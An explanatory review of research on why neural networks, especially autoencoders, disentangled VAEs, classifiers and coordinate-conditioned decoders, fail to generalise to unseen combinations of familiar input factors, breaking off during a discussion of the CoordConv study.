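# Why neural networks fail to generalise to unseen combinations of input factors

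## Factors, combinations and held-out regions

Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Most current AI is built on neural networks, which are layered functions with many adjustable numbers. These networks generalise compositionally only unreliably, even when the parts are as simple as a colour and a shape.

Suppose a network learns to draw a picture from a colour and a shape, and its training pictures are all red squares and blue circles. After enough training, it draws both without a mistake. It is then given "red" and "circle", which it has seen thousands of times but never together. The network might draw a red circle, but it might also draw a red square, a blue circle, or a half-transparent overlay of the two. Any of these outcomes is consistent with a perfect record on the training pictures. Recognition has the same problem. Camposampiero,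 Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give the example of a model that learns its labels from yellow apples and green bananas and must then label a green apple.

### The terms

A factor of variation is one independent way in which inputs differ, such as colour, shape or horizontal position. A combination is one value for each factor, such as (red, circle) or x = 14 with y = 20. All possible combinations form the Cartesian product of the factors' values. The training support is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. The held-out region is the set of combinations missing from the training data whose individual factor values all occur there. Compositional generalisation means producing correct outputs for these held-out combinations.

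Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, set a stricter standard. They specify in advance which training supports are fair and require generalisation from every one of them, so that success cannot depend on a lucky choice of training images.

Some process generates each image from its factor values. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) write this process as x = g(y), where y lists the factor values and x is the image. The function g is the same in training and testing, and only the choice of y changes. A network that generates images from factor values has to approximate g, and a network that recognises factor values in images has to approximate its inverse. An encoder is the part of a network that maps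 data to an internal code (a list of numbers giving the activity of some layer), and a decoder is the part that maps a code to data.

A code is disentangled, or factorised, if each part of it depends on only one factor. Changing a red square to a red circle, for example, leaves the numbers that encode colour unchanged. By contrast, a unit that responds only to red squares encodes red and square as a single item, called a conjunction, so it cannot help represent a red circle.

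### What a held-out region looks like

Two factors with six values each make a grid of 36 cells, one cell per combination. Filled cells are in the training support here, and dots mark the held-out region:

```
hole in the middle      missing corner        scattered cells

■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■             ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■           ■ · · ■ · ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■             ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■           · · ■ · · ■
■ ■ · · ■ ■             ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■           · ■ · ■ · ·
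■ ■ · · ■ ■             · · · ■ ■ ■           ■ · · · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■             · · · ■ ■ ■           · · ■ · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■             · · · ■ ■ ■           · ■ · · · ■
```

Every row and every column contains at least one filled cell, meaning that each value of each factor occurs in training. In the left grid, the third column has two empty cells, but its value still occurs with four values of the other factor.

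Published studies use all three layouts. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), Liang, Qian and colleagues train a network to draw a blurred spot at a given position. They hold out either a square in the middle of the range of positions or an equal area in the bottom left corner. Schott and colleagues hold out a corner of the block of all factor values. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh scatter the training cells, and each value occurs in a fixed number of combinations, sometimes as few as two.

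The difference between a hole and a corner matters only when the factors have an order. With positions, training examples surround a hole on all sides, so a method that only blends nearby examples has some chance of working there, whereas the far end of a missing corner has neighbours on one side at best. Colours and shapes have no natural order, so reordering the rows and columns can turn a two-by-two hole in the middle into a two-by-two corner.

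Deleting a whole row creates a different problem, because one value of a factor then never occurs in training. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, distinguish the two problems by a condition they call compositional support, which holds when each factor, taken alone, has the same values in testing as in training. Where it fails, the network has to interpolate if the missing value lies between known ones, or extrapolate if it lies beyond them. Schott and colleagues test each case separately. Training on small hearts and large squares and testing on small squares and large hearts tests combinations, while training on small and medium-sized objects and testing on large ones tests extrapolation. A network that fails on large objects may have had no information about what they look like. This can't explain failure in a held-out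 region, because the training data there include every value of each factor.

With three or more factors, some unseen combinations are less familiar than others. Camposampiero and colleagues count how many factor values a test item shares with the closest item in the training data. If the test item is a small blue cube and training included small blue balls, the two share two values out of three, and a network that has stored "small and blue" as a conjunction may still succeed. If no training item had any two of the three values together, stored pairs don't help, and the network needs separate knowledge of size, colour and shape. The group trained more than 5,000 vision models across the whole range. Nearly all were perfect on combinations of the kind they had trained on, and none handled unseen values well. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values. Results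 on "unseen combinations" in two papers can therefore come from quite different tests.

### How many combinations there are

If there are k factors with n values each, there are n·k values to learn and nᵏ combinations. Ten factors with ten values each give 100 values and ten billion combinations. A dataset of 400 million images would cover at most 4 per cent of those combinations. Adding an eleventh factor with ten values would reduce that maximum to 0.4 per cent.

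Even in a toy dataset, the possible combinations of factors far outnumber the individual factor values. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) built a set of images of simple white shapes on black from 3 outlines, 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. These 113 values combine to give 737,280 images.

Real datasets cover the grid very unevenly. Uselis and colleagues (2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a large public dataset of captioned images, and found most of the table empty. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent. Collecting more images fills some cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of factors, and no dataset keeps pace.

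### Why separate codes looked like the answer

The hope that disentangled codes would solve this goes back to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*. They began by criticising methods that generalise only locally, such as nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new input after the most similar known ones. These methods need examples from every region of the input space in which the right answer changes, and the number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors. They need on the order of N parameters or examples to tell N regions apart. A code of many units that switch on and off independently can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions with on the order of N parameters, because each parameter is used for many inputs that are not neighbours of one another.

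Bengio and colleagues added to this counting argument the assumption that different underlying factors generate the data, and that most of what one learns about one factor holds in many configurations of the others. A good code should therefore separate the factors. It should also keep all of them, since nobody knows in advance which ones a later task will need. Disentanglement differs in this way from invariance, where a code deliberately discards some factors. A year later, in *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) named disentangling as one of four main challenges for the field.

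Higgins and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. They used a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn together to reproduce images through a narrow code, and raised the weight β of a penalty that pushes the units of the code towards statistical independence. They stated that a model that learns the factors can recombine them and so handle data outside the range of its training examples. Their training set, about 55 per cent of the full collection, included all sizes and all outlines but no small squares. Their first check, made on the encoder's code, supported the idea.

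Suppose the code is a pair (a, b), where a depends only on colour and b only on shape. One small readout names the colour from a, and another names the shape from b. The colour readout has learned from red squares to answer "red" at a certain value of a. A red circle produces exactly the same value, because shape has no influence on a, so the readout answers "red" again. The same reasoning applies to the shape readout and b. Although the combination is new, neither readout receives a new input, so both answer correctly.

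If what a network learned about each factor carried over to all settings of the others, it would need far less training data. In the shapes dataset of Higgins and colleagues, it could train on one base image plus every image that differs from it in a single factor, 109 in total, and generalise to the other 737,171.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the parts of the code must stay separate for the red circle itself, even though the encoder was trained without red circles. Schott and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantees for recovering the true factors hold only for the training distribution. Second, whatever processes the code must also keep its parts separate. The two readouts do so by construction, but an ordinary decoder's first layer receives the whole code at once and can compute "red and square" as easily as "red". So although Bengio and colleagues' assumption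 about the world may well be right, a trained decoder may not use it. Liang and colleagues call the link from disentanglement to recombination a widely held assumption, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between the two as unclear.

### What the training data leave open

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones on the training examples. For a drawing network f̂ and a training support T, a common choice is

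L(f̂) = Σ over c in T of ‖f̂(c) − f(c)‖²,

where f(c) is the correct picture for combination c. The sum runs over T and nothing else. Take a network that draws everything correctly and add to it any function that is zero on T. The loss stays at zero, whatever the addition does in the held-out region. Even with outputs of a single yes or no per cell, the grid with scattered cells above, where 24 cells are missing, allows 2²⁴ functions that agree on all the training data, or almost 17 million. Training does alter what a network does in the held-out region, but only as a side effect, through weights that the seen and unseen combinations share.

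The usual guarantees of learning theory don't apply to held-out combinations, because they cover only new examples from the training distribution, where these combinations have probability zero. Many functions fit the training data, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias consists of the preferences built into the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

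Wiedemer and colleagues show that a network's architecture can determine whether it generalises to unseen combinations. Their networks draw pictures of two sprites, small figures that each have a position, shape, size and colour. In each training picture, one sprite stays in a fixed base state while the other varies. The training set therefore includes every state of each sprite, but no picture in which both sprites differ from the base state. The drawings are scored with R², which is 1 for perfect output, 0 for output no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on pictures like those in its training set and −0.500 over all combinations. A network built to draw each sprite separately and then overlay them scored 0.957 and 0.951. Both networks had the same training data and fitted it almost equally well, so the difference over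 all combinations comes from the assumption built into the second network's architecture.

Such an assumption can be enough. If the sprites never overlap, a picture is the sum of what each sprite contributes. A picture with both sprites in unusual states then equals the picture with only the first unusual, plus the picture with only the second unusual, minus the picture with both in their base state. The training set contains those three pictures. But the assumption has to match how the factors combine. Colour and shape do not add up in pixels this way, so a red square plus a blue circle minus a blue square is not a red circle.

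## Measured disentanglement and performance on unseen combinations

If a network must encode factors separately to recombine them, models that separate the factors better should also do better on combinations held out of training. Several groups have tested this since 2016, mostly with autoencoders. The first results were encouraging, but later studies held out more combinations, and most found that the models failed. This raised the question of whether the encoder or the decoder was failing.

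Most of these studies use a variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each image x, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for every unit of the code. The network samples a code z from these Gaussian distributions, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second, the independence penalty, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) departs from a fixed distribution p(z) in which all units are independent, so a higher β also lets less information through the code. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty. Researchers calculate a disentanglement score separately, after training, on images whose factor values they know. The score of Higgins and colleagues uses pairs of images that differ in one factor and measures how accurately a linear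 classifier identifies that factor from the change in the code. For another common score, DCI, researchers train a model to predict the factors from the codes and use its weights to check whether each unit helps predict only one factor.

### The first results

Higgins and colleagues trained VAEs with β = 4 and β = 0 on their 55 per cent subset of the white shapes, then computed their score on combinations they had left out. The β = 4 model still scored well on these, and the β = 0 model scored significantly worse. The reported figures are somewhat inflated because the group trained ten copies of each model, scored each three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores.

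The score also misses mistakes about outline, which turned out to matter a great deal. The classifier chooses only between horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. An encoder that gave every small square the code of a small oval could still pass, because moving the square would still change the position units.

A second experiment by the same group hinted at this. They gave the trained encoder images of mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, and connected it through a linear map to a decoder trained to draw these new shapes. With the β = 4 encoder, the system reproduced position, size and rotation well but slightly mixed up the outlines. The average normalised pixel error was 0.42, compared with 0.93 for the β = 0 encoder.

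A high β also penalises the information that the code carries about the image, so the encoder may discard detail. In *Structured Disentangled Representations*, Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) therefore split the penalty into parts with separate weights. One part is the total correlation, which compares the joint distribution of the units with the product of their individual distributions and is zero when the units are independent. They applied it once between groups of units and once within each group, which let them separate discrete factors from continuous ones. They reported better disentanglement and generalisation "even to unseen combinations of factors".

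The evidence for that claim was a set of redrawn images of handwritten digits, according to *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023). Some pairings of a digit with a feature such as line thickness were missing from training. Mahon and colleagues object that a good redrawing proves little about the network's internal code, since a network that had only learned to copy its input would produce one too.

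### Leaving more out

Montero, Bowers and colleagues suspect in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) that the early successes came from easy train/test splits. Their earlier paper, *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), compared tests that left different amounts of data out of training. VAEs with highly disentangled codes managed the easiest test, recombination-to-element, in which a single combination of all the factors was missing. The same kind of model failed at recombination-to-range, in which every image with a certain pairing of factor values was missing, for example all squares in the right half of the picture, whatever their size or rotation.

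Schott and colleagues found a similar decline across 17 learning methods. The methods had moderate success on artificial datasets such as 3DShapes, which contains rendered images of solids in a room with coloured walls and floor. They did much worse on more realistic images and harder splits.

Mahon and colleagues turned the question into a classification task. They picked a shape and a size, removed every image with that pairing and trained a VAE on the rest. They then trained a small network to predict the factor values from the VAE's codes, again without that pairing, and tested it on the removed images. They repeated this for five to eight pairings on each of three datasets: dSprites, which is the published version of the white shapes; 3DShapes; and MPI3D, which shows objects on the end of a robot arm.

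The table gives the results for two of their seven models, β-VAE (the method of Higgins and colleagues) and MTD, which learns directly from the factor labels. The figures are percentages, rescaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The columns headed "random" give results for ordinary test images drawn at random.

| Dataset and factor | β-VAE, missing pairing | β-VAE, random | MTD, missing pairing | MTD, random |
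|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 0 | 82 | 0 | 100 |
| dSprites, size | 62 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| 3DShapes, shape | 33 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
| 3DShapes, size | 68 | 97 | 0.5 | 100 |
| MPI3D, shape | 89 | 91 | 23 | 100 |
| MPI3D, size | 4 | 77 | 0 | 95 |

β-VAE typically gets one factor roughly right and loses the other. On dSprites it loses the shape, and on MPI3D the size. MTD is almost perfect on familiar pairings and close to useless on the missing one, so having the labels did not help. When Mahon and colleagues required shape and size to be right together, no model got above 1 per cent on dSprites or 3 per cent on MPI3D, and the best result on 3DShapes was 30 per cent.

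Some of these joint figures look unreliable. On MPI3D, for instance, a model called PartedVAE scores 81 for shape, 92 for size and 0 for the two together, which can't all be true of the same images. But the single-factor figures are enough to show the collapse.

### Whether the scores predict anything

A model could fail these tests and still fail less than a more entangled one. Here the studies contradict each other.

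Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), trained VAEs on a random tenth of the images in dSprites and in the photographic version of MPI3D. They froze each network and fitted linear readouts to its activity, using few labelled images (500 in the main comparison). Raising β tended to raise the disentanglement scores, but it lowered performance on new combinations. In most cases β = 0 did best, although it had done worse in the comparison by Higgins and colleagues. Readouts often performed better when fitted to the layers just before or after the code than to the code itself. An autoencoder that encoded each image as a short string of discrete symbols did better than the VAEs, especially with few labels.

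Training on a random tenth of the images is a fairly easy test, though. In their version of dSprites, each pair of horizontal and vertical positions occurs in 180 images, so about 18 of these remain in training. Almost every pair of factor values appears in training, and only the full combination is new. A stronger penalty also removes information from the code, so some of the drop at high β may come from lost detail and have little to do with recombination.

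Mahon and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. All ten disentanglement scores they computed correlated positively with accuracy on the missing pairings, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.85 when they pooled the three datasets. The highest coefficient was for their own score, which measures how well a single unit predicts each factor and matches each factor to a different unit. They designed it because existing scores match each factor to its most informative unit separately, so two factors can be matched to the same unit. The supposedly disentangled models were not very disentangled by this measure. For β-VAE on dSprites, the single matching units scored 25 on average, while a network using the whole code scored 89.

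The evidence for the correlation comes from only six models on one dataset, 3DShapes, because accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was too low for anything to correlate with it. A correlation pooled across the datasets partly reflects 3DShapes being easier. The 2021 paper from Montero's group had found no relationship, but it used only two models and one score, and it judged success by pixel error, which depends on the decoder as well as the code.

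Nobody seems to have shown a link that holds across splits and datasets between measured disentanglement and performance on unseen combinations. But if typical VAEs separate the factors as poorly as Mahon and colleagues found, their failures on unseen combinations are weak evidence that disentanglement itself does not help. A better test would start from models that separate the factors almost perfectly.

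### Wrong codes and wrong drawings

Montero and colleagues built such models in 2022 and used them to look inside the network. An autoencoder can get a red circle wrong in two ways. In an encoder error, the encoder gives the red circle the wrong code for its colour and shape. In a decoder error, the code is right but the decoder draws the wrong picture from it. The output alone doesn't show which error occurred.

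To get well-separated codes, they trained on a composition task. The network receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to draw the first image with the shape of the second. It encodes both images and mixes the codes unit by unit:

z_out = z₁ ⊙ (1 − c) + z₂ ⊙ c,

where ⊙ multiplies matching units and c, which depends on the instruction, determines which units come from the second image. This only works well if the requested property has units of its own. The network also had to redraw both input images, so its encoder and decoder formed a normal autoencoder. The models they present typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 on an alignment measure based on DCI.

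They then removed whole ranges of pairings from the training data. On dSprites, squares never appeared in the right half. On 3DShapes, the capsule-shaped "pill" never appeared in the blue and purple half of the colour range, and on MPI3D the cylinder was missing from half of the arm's vertical range. The models redrew their training images well, but given a square on the right, they typically drew an ellipse in the correct place. Pills became spheres of the correct colour, and cylinders became pyramids at the correct height.

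The models also encoded unseen combinations incorrectly. For each factor, Montero and colleagues found the unit that tracked it best, then plotted the images' codes on those units. The codes for familiar combinations formed a grid, with a gap where the unseen combinations should have been. On dSprites and 3DShapes, the codes for unseen combinations overlapped with those for familiar ones instead of filling the gap. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller and the codes were more scattered.

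Two further experiments give more direct evidence that the encoder is at fault. In one, they dropped the decoder and trained the encoder alone to output the true factor values, and it made the same kind of mistake. In the other, they trained a complete model on all combinations, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder with the pairings missing. The errors came back, and they had to come from the encoder because the frozen decoder had already learned to draw squares on the right.

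Whether a model failed also depended on which factors were in the missing combination. In 3DShapes, wall colour and floor colour affect different pixels, so a network can infer each from a separate part of the image, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. When Montero and colleagues removed all images with warm-coloured floors and cold-coloured walls from the training set, the models encoded and reconstructed the unseen images correctly. They also succeeded when the training images never showed cylinders or spheres with a salmon background.

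A model with discrete units also failed on the missing squares, which suggests that shape is difficult not only because it is discrete while a VAE's units are continuous. The spatial broadcast decoder, a different decoder design, handled circles in the middle of the picture when none had appeared there in training. It failed on squares in the middle when training had included triangles there but no squares.

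Montero and colleagues conclude that the models associate images with factor values without learning how the factors combine to produce an image. This fits the difference between wall colours and shapes, but it is still an interpretation, since the experiments show where the codes are in the latent space and do not explain how the encoder computes them.

Dittadi's 2022 thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, also separates failures of the encoder from failures of the models that use its codes. It covers 1,080 VAEs trained on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, which appeared in only eight of its twelve colours during training. With weak supervision, many VAEs reached DCI scores above 0.99. Small networks then learned to predict the factors from the codes of images in only some of those eight colours.

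When the encoder had seen a colour but the predictor had not, fully disentangled codes reliably gave very low errors, while other codes gave mixed results. This supports the argument for separate codes, provided the encoder has seen the colours. For the four colours the encoder had never seen, disentanglement made no difference to the predictor. The encoder very often got the cube's rotation wrong for these colours, even though it had seen those rotations before.

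A new colour is a new factor value, so this was not strictly a held-out region. But the argument for separate codes requires an encoder to keep colour and rotation separate on unfamiliar images, and these encoders didn't. Adding noise to the training images made them considerably more robust, but a high disentanglement score did not. In a follow-up with 11,520 robot-control policies that used such codes, Dittadi found that disentanglement had negligible benefit even for colours in the encoder's training data.

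Mahon and colleagues present their classification test as a test of the encoder too, because it does not involve reconstructing the image. But their readout was also trained without the missing combination, so it might itself have learned that small things are never squares. To address this, they tried a linear readout, which did even worse. They argue that the readout is therefore not at fault, since a linear one could not learn such a rule. This conclusion seems premature, because once small squares are removed from training, small size is evidence against "square", and a linear readout can give it some weight. The experiments in which Montero and colleagues trained the encoder alone or froze the decoder are therefore better evidence for encoder error.

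### The evaluation of November 2025

All of this work used small models, mostly autoencoders. Camposampiero and colleagues studied the same question in standard image classifiers, which they trained with labels for every factor. They did more than 5,000 training runs, covering six datasets and most of the common architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Their protocol marks off a range of values for each factor. In the hardest test of recombination, they remove every training image in which any two factors have values in their marked ranges. Some test images then share only one factor value with their nearest training image, so memorised pairs of values don't help, and the group treats this as a test of both disentanglement and recombination. An answer counts only if every label is right. The older procedure, which Montero's group used, removes combinations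 for one pair of factors at a time and needs a new training run for each pair. It ranked the model families in the same order, with accuracy about 11.6 per cent higher on average.

A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, got 42 per cent of the test images right on MPI3D, 25 per cent on CLEVR (rendered scenes of simple solids) and 11 per cent on I-RAVEN (figures from visual puzzles). Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Certain pairings, such as shape with size, were consistently harder than others, as Montero and colleagues also found.

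The largest improvement came from giving each factor its own sub-network, which raised the three figures to 71, 54 and 76 per cent. This also adds 300 to 600 per cent to the number of parameters, which could explain the gain. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore also tested a smaller version, in which each factor has its own first layer and output but all factors share the layers between. It reached 54, 54 and 66 per cent with only 6 to 16 per cent more parameters, so extra size can hardly explain its results. A more likely reason is that training on the labels for one factor no longer changes the first layer of another. Even with a separate sub-network and labels for every factor, the larger network still got almost half of the CLEVR images wrong.

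### Why the decoder remains untested

These studies provide good evidence that encoders fail on unseen combinations. They provide much less evidence about decoders, because a decoder in an autoencoder receives only what its encoder produces. If the encoder gives a square on the right the code for an ellipse on the right, the decoder draws an ellipse, which is the correct drawing for that code. The wrong picture therefore doesn't show whether the decoder would have drawn a square if it had received the correct code.

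The cases where the encoder succeeded provide little evidence about whether a decoder can handle unseen combinations. With wall and floor colours, the decoder can colour the wall using one unit and the floor using another, without ever combining the two. The frozen decoder had seen every combination in training, and the 2025 classifiers have no decoder. The readouts in the other studies take the decoder's place, but their task is easier because a readout can ignore position when it identifies a shape, while a decoder needs both shape and position to determine the value of a single pixel.

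To test the decoder alone, an experimenter has to define the code in advance for every combination, seen or unseen, and train a decoder on it without an encoder, as Liang and colleagues did. If the encoder and decoder were trained together, one could still combine the shape units from a square on the left with the position units from a heart on the right and give the decoder this mixture. But if the drawing came out wrong, the mixture might be at fault rather than the decoder. The two networks developed their code from the same incomplete set of images, and that training did not determine which code a square on the right should have.

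## What a decoder draws when its input factors are already separate

Liang and colleagues tested the decoder alone in an experiment they first released as *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations* (2025). Their decoder receives a correct code, with x and y in separate units, even for positions it never saw in training, so a wrong picture at those positions must come from the decoder.

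### The task

The network receives two coordinates and has to draw one blurred dark spot at that position, in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The spot is a Gaussian bump, which is darkest at its centre and fades along a bell curve in every direction. For position (x, y), the darkness of the pixel in column i and row j is

g(i − x) · g(j − y), with g(d) = exp(−d²/4σ²),

where σ sets the width of the bump. The first term depends only on x and describes a vertical stripe. The second depends only on y and describes a horizontal stripe. Multiplying them leaves only the place where the stripes cross.

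A decoder could therefore draw the bump at all 784 whole-pixel positions after learning 28 vertical stripes, 28 horizontal stripes and how to multiply one by the other. Liang and colleagues measure the compositional complexity of a function by the smallest number of such products that add up to it. The bump's darkness is a single product, the lowest possible complexity, so it is hard to think of an easier test of recombination.

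They tried four input codes:

| Code | Input for x = 8 | How alike the codes for x = 8 and x = 9 are |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 28 units, all off except one | No more alike than the codes for 8 and 28 |
| Bump | 28 units, with activity that peaks at position 8 and fades on both sides | Very similar |
| Positional | The values of a fixed set of waves at position 8 | Similar |
| Ramp | One unit, with activity proportional to 8 | Very similar |

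A separate set of units encodes the y coordinate in the same way. All four codes are therefore perfectly disentangled before training starts.

The first kind of decoder was a convolutional network with about 315,000 adjustable parameters, which applies small filters across the image and enlarges the code into a picture layer by layer. The second was a multilayer perceptron with about 272,000 parameters, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Both used ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Training minimised the squared error.

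Whether the training pictures left out the central square or the bottom left corner, the decoder had practised every x and every y.

### Several bumps instead of one

The decoders drew the training positions with low error, but in the held-out region the error rose sharply and the pictures often contained several bumps instead of one. This happened with every code. Liang and colleagues show error maps and pictures for the bump and ramp codes, and report without pictures that the one-hot and positional codes also failed. The multilayer perceptrons gave similar results, so convolution alone can't explain the failure.

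With the bump and ramp codes, the decoders had some success near the border of the held-out region, though the degree differed between the two. This is expected, because under these codes a position one pixel inside the region has almost the same input as a trained position one pixel outside it, which is not the case with a one-hot code. A decoder whose output changes smoothly will draw almost the same picture for both positions, placing the bump about a pixel from where it should be and adding little error. Success at the border is therefore weak evidence of recombination, and the middle of the held-out region is a better place to test for it.

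The bumps that the decoders drew there tended to line up with the requested x or the requested y. The decoders had evidently used both coordinates, and each coordinate on its own corresponded to a sensible set of places, but the decoders combined the two incorrectly.

### The OR kernel

Liang and colleagues propose that, for an unseen position, the decoder outputs a superposition, or blend, of memorised training pictures, some that share the requested x and some that share the requested y. In their lay summary, they write that the network "simply stitched together bits of remembered examples".

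To make this precise they use a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar the network treats them as being. Let κx be 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and let κy do the same for y. Their kernel is

K = κx + κy − κxκy.

The kernel equals 1 if the positions match in x or in y, hence the label "OR". For the query (14, 14), the training positions (14, 3) and (5, 14) score 1, while (5, 3) scores 0. The last term prevents a position that matches in both coordinates from counting twice. No training position matches a query in the held-out region in both coordinates, so for these queries the last term is always zero and the kernel reduces to κx + κy.

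A kernel that required both coordinates to match, κxκy, would instead describe a pure lookup table. At an unseen position, it would return 0 for every training picture, so none of them would contribute to the output. A decoder that had learned the two stripes and multiplied them would draw a single bump, which would overlap only with the pictures of nearby positions.

Liang and colleagues had the trained decoder draw both held-out and training positions. They measured how many dark pixels each held-out picture shared with each training picture, then compared the resulting matrix with the OR kernel, with each row of the kernel divided by its sum. The two patterns look similar. They also computed matrices over all positions using cosine similarity and the distance between pictures. The decoder with bump codes showed clearer blocks than the one with ramp codes, and both showed extra diagonal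 bands because a bump has width and overlaps its neighbours.

Liang and colleagues give no figure for how well the patterns agree, and the kernel can describe only the part of the matrix that compares held-out pictures with training pictures. Two training pictures with the same x and y values far apart score 1 under the OR rule, but they share no dark pixels because the decoder draws each with one bump in the right place. The formula is best read as a description of which memorised pictures show up in a failed drawing. It doesn't establish that the network computes anything of this form.

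A second test looks at the decoder from the input side. Write D(x, y) for the picture the decoder draws, x̄ for the average of the x codes over all training positions, and ȳ for the average of the y codes. For an unseen position, Liang and colleagues found that

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y).

With the bump code, the average ȳ spreads faint activity over all the y units, so it doesn't indicate any particular position. The first picture on the right therefore depends almost entirely on x, and the second almost entirely on y. Their sum resembles the failed drawing. So when given x = 14 and y = 14 together, the decoder roughly draws one picture for each and adds them.

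This test suits codes with many units, such as the bump code for which Liang and colleagues show the result. With a ramp code, the average would be a single number near the middle of the range, which is also the code for a definite position. The result is good evidence that the two coordinates contribute by addition. It is weaker evidence that the decoder adds stored pictures, because any sum of a function of x and a function of y would pass this kind of test, apart from a constant.

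### A worked example

Suppose the hole is 8 by 8 pixels and covers columns 11 to 18 and rows 11 to 18, which leaves 784 − 64 = 720 training positions. A query at (14, 14) shares its x coordinate with 20 training positions, since 8 of the 28 positions in its column lie in the hole. It shares its y coordinate with another 20. The two groups don't overlap, because only the query itself matches in both coordinates. The OR kernel returns 1 for these 40 positions and 0 for the other 680, so dividing by the sum gives each of the 40 a weight of 1/40.

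Adding up 40 bumps with these weights produces two faint lines, each with a gap where it crosses the hole. In the sketch below, each symbol stands for a block of two by two pixels and × marks the place where the bump belongs:

```
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · · · · · ·
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ · × · · ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
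· · · · · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · ■ · · · · · · ·
```

With σ = 1, the lines reach only about 9 per cent of the darkness of a proper bump. The blend reaches only about 0.1 per cent at the requested position, so the picture is blank where the decoder should have drawn a bump. Both lines point towards that position, and multiplying two complete stripes would have marked it. Adding pictures can't mark it, because none of the pictures in the sum has anything there.

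The real drawings are less regular than this broken cross and contain a few distinct bumps. Liang and colleagues allow for this when they write that the network superposes "all or some" of the matching examples. If only the nearest training picture on each arm contributed, for instance, the blend would have four separate bumps around the hole. The OR kernel weights the pictures equally, so it gets the rows and columns right but can't predict which of the 40 pictures dominate.

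### Blending along a single factor

Superposition also occurs with a single input factor. Liang and colleagues also trained a convolutional decoder to draw one handwritten "4" from the MNIST digit dataset, rotated to any angle θ. The input was (cos θ, sin θ), and the training images left out all angles between 160 and 200 degrees.

For angles in this gap, the decoder drew something very close to a pixel-by-pixel blend of the images at the gap's edges, 160 and 200 degrees, instead of a rotated 4. If the blend follows the angle linearly, the output at 170 degrees is three quarters the 160-degree image and one quarter the 200-degree image. At 180 degrees, where the digit should be upside down, the output is then two overlaid half-strength 4s, tilted 20 degrees to either side of that position.

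The gap here removes values of the only factor, so the decoder has to interpolate. This is harder than it first appears, because every angle in the gap has a cosine below −0.94 and no training angle does. Still, the digit stays the same throughout, and the training images show it across the other 320 degrees, so the decoder could in principle have learned how rotation changes an image and applied that in the gap. Instead, its output moved in a straight line in pixel space from one training image to another.

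Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network memorises its training images and superposes them, but that may be too strong. A network that had learned no rule for rotation would draw much the same blend if its output changed evenly across the gap, whether or not it stored the two edge images separately. The drawings do show that smooth behaviour between known examples is not enough for generalisation, because averaging two differently rotated images of a 4 does not produce a 4.

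### Other networks given the same coordinates

Seven years earlier, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, had set an almost identical problem and found that the architecture determined the outcome. Their networks received exact x and y coordinates and had to switch on the matching pixel of a 64 by 64 canvas. In one test, they trained the networks on three quadrants and tested them on the fourth, leaving one corner out of training.

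Ordinary convolutional decoders reached up to 99.6 per cent accuracy on the three training quadrants and close to zero on the held-out fourth. When Liu and colleagues instead withheld a random fifth of the positions, so that every test pixel had trained pixels close by, the best decoder still reached only 86 per cent test accuracy, after more than an hour of training. Making the decoders larger didn't help.

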